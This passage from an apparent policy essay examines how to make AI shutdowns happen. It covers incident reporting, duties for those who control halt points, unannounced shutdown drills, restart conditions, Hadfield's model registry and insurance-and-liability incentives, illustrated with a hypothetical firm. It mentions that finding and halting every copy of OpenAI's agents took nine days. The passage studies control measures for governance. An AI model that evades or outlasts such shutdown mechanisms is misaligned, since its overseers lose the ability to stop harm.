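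Customers can be another independent source of evidence. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk system and sees a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authorities. Perez proposes that the company tell both at once, and that the authorities be required to give a reasoned decision by a deadline if the evidence is credible. The rule can still be changed before it applies, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027.

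### Showing that a stop will work

All these measures assume that a stop would prevent the harm. If it prevented only half of the harm, the hypothetical firm would save $50 million by stopping, so it would have even less reason to stop. Operators are therefore more likely to use a stop that everyone expects to work.

Perez would require everyone who controls a point where an agent can be halted to maintain the means to halt it there and to use them when ordered. That could include the developer, the company running the agent and the cloud provider. They would have to agree to a binding plan for working together before the agent went into use. Perez would also let the responsible agency send emergency orders directly to cloud providers and other companies that carry an agent's traffic, something no law in force does.

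Voluntary cooperation has worked before, though it was fragile. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

#### Drills

A drill can show whether a shutdown plan works. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program switches off some of the company's servers at random during working hours, so engineers have to build services that keep running without them. An AI company could move customers to a backup for an hour every few months. It would learn which customers had no working fallback, and a later emergency shutdown might alarm people less.

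Companies could run shutdown drills and publish how long it took to find and halt every copy of a model. The nine days OpenAI took in July would have been a poor result. But a company can prepare for a drill it knows is coming, and detailed results could help an attacker. To reduce both problems, an evaluator could choose when to hold the drill, without warning the company, and publish only the main figures. Even a well-tested mechanism can fail in use. When SpaceX's first full Starship rocket went out of control in 2023, it took about 40 seconds to break up after the destruct charges fired.

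#### Restart conditions

Agreeing in advance on how a model may return to service can reduce the cost of stopping it by shortening the stop. If the hypothetical firm's switching loss grows in proportion to the length of the stop, the firm loses $80 million a day. A stop of less than 30 hours would then cost under $100 million, so the firm would choose it over continuing to run the model.

The company could agree beforehand who will test the repair, what result is good enough and how quickly the tester must answer. Perez wants emergency orders to name who can certify that the conditions are met. But nobody can write a precise test for a fault they haven't imagined, and a tight deadline could bring a dangerous model back too soon. If the tester isn't satisfied in time, the model should stay off, even though this makes the company's cost harder to predict.

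#### Preparing for a stop that fails

Perez assumes that some stops will fail and wants the law to limit the damage. An agent that controls physical equipment would need a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password. Such a control would have helped the child with the overheating oven.

The law could require a delay before some actions become final. A bank might hold a large transfer, or a company might keep deleted files recoverable for a few days. A person would then have time to cancel the action, so stopping the system late could still prevent most of the harm. Perez would limit this to actions dangerous enough to justify the delay. Institutions would also keep offline copies of essential records, and people would have the right to store copies of their medical and financial records where no agent could reach them.

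These protections are useful even if the operator never wants to stop. They may also make the operator more complacent, because it can expect other people's backups to limit the damage.

### Registration as a condition of market access

In *Building an Off Switch for AI* (2023), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield proposes a different kind of off-switch. She starts from the fact that private companies build advanced models because they expect to sell them. Governments already decide who may take part in a market by registering companies and workers and making banks and employers check those registrations.

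Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly propose that each country create a registry of advanced models. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's training data, size, known capabilities, test results and safeguards. It would be illegal to sell, give away or buy an unregistered model or its services. If officials found a serious danger, they could cancel the registration, and customers and banks would have to stop dealing with the developer's model. The government wouldn't need to check every transaction, because each buyer would have its own reason to obey.

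If the invented firm were certain to lose its registration for five days after ignoring a serious alarm, carrying on would cost it $150 million in profit, more than the $140 million gap. Unlike a court award after a disaster, this penalty would apply even if no harm occurred.

Registration would have done little about OpenAI's agents in July, because the company was testing them, not selling them. A criminal could keep using a copy of an unregistered model. Suddenly cancelling a registration could cut off a hospital that had no backup, so officials would need a way to phase in the cancellation when the danger allowed. Perez notes that a later version of Hadfield's proposal sets no time limit on suspensions, which could leave a company waiting indefinitely.

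David Sacks objects to any approval agency for AI, which he calls "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he expects long queues for testing and approval and thinks they would handicap the United States against China. The objection about queues is weaker against Hadfield's first stage, in which developers only disclose information, than against the later stage, when the registry could require particular tests and become a licensing system.

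### Combining two measures

Suppose the invented firm must carry $4 billion of insurance, and the policy pays $70 million towards a halt when an agreed alarm goes off. The firm also offers customers an older, safe model for free during a halt, which halves its switching loss to $75 million. The table combines the figures for the firm and its insurer.

| Measures | Expected damages avoided | Cost of stopping | Choice | Chance of harm above which they gain by stopping |
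|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $240 million | Carry on | 4.8 percent |
| Insurance | $180 million | $240 million | Carry on | 2.7 percent |
| Older model | $100 million | $165 million | Carry on | 3.3 percent |
| Both | $180 million | $165 million | Stop | 1.8 percent |

With both measures, the firm stops, though neither would have been enough alone. After the insurer's payment, stopping costs the firm $95 million and avoids $100 million in expected damages. The insurer pays $70 million to avoid an expected loss of $80 million.

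The margin is thin enough that the firm would again choose not to stop if the older model kept fewer customers than expected. The two would also still accept a 1.5 percent chance of harm, although society would want the system stopped if the chance were above 0.75 percent.

#### Measures that cause too many stops

Full compensation is the measure most likely to cause needless stops. A firm that lost nothing by stopping would stop at the slightest suspicion, and its users would still lose $60 million each time. A broad safe harbour has the same weakness for products that cost the operator little to halt, because it removes the operator's reason to consider its customers.

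Higher liability alone is less likely to make operators stop too readily. Because the invented firm fears losing customers, it would stop too readily only if it had to pay more than 160 percent of the harm. But combining full liability with a sector-wide stop would make it too willing to stop. At a 0.5 percent chance of harm, the firm would lose $90 million by stopping and avoid $100 million in damages, so it would stop, even though society would lose at least $150 million to avoid the same $100 million. Making the firm also pay for its users' losses would correct this, so in that case a safe harbour that excuses those payments would do more harm than good.

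If the company blamed a safety officer only for missed stops, the officer would halt systems too often. The board could instead review needless and missed stops together, judging each decision by the evidence the officer had at the time.
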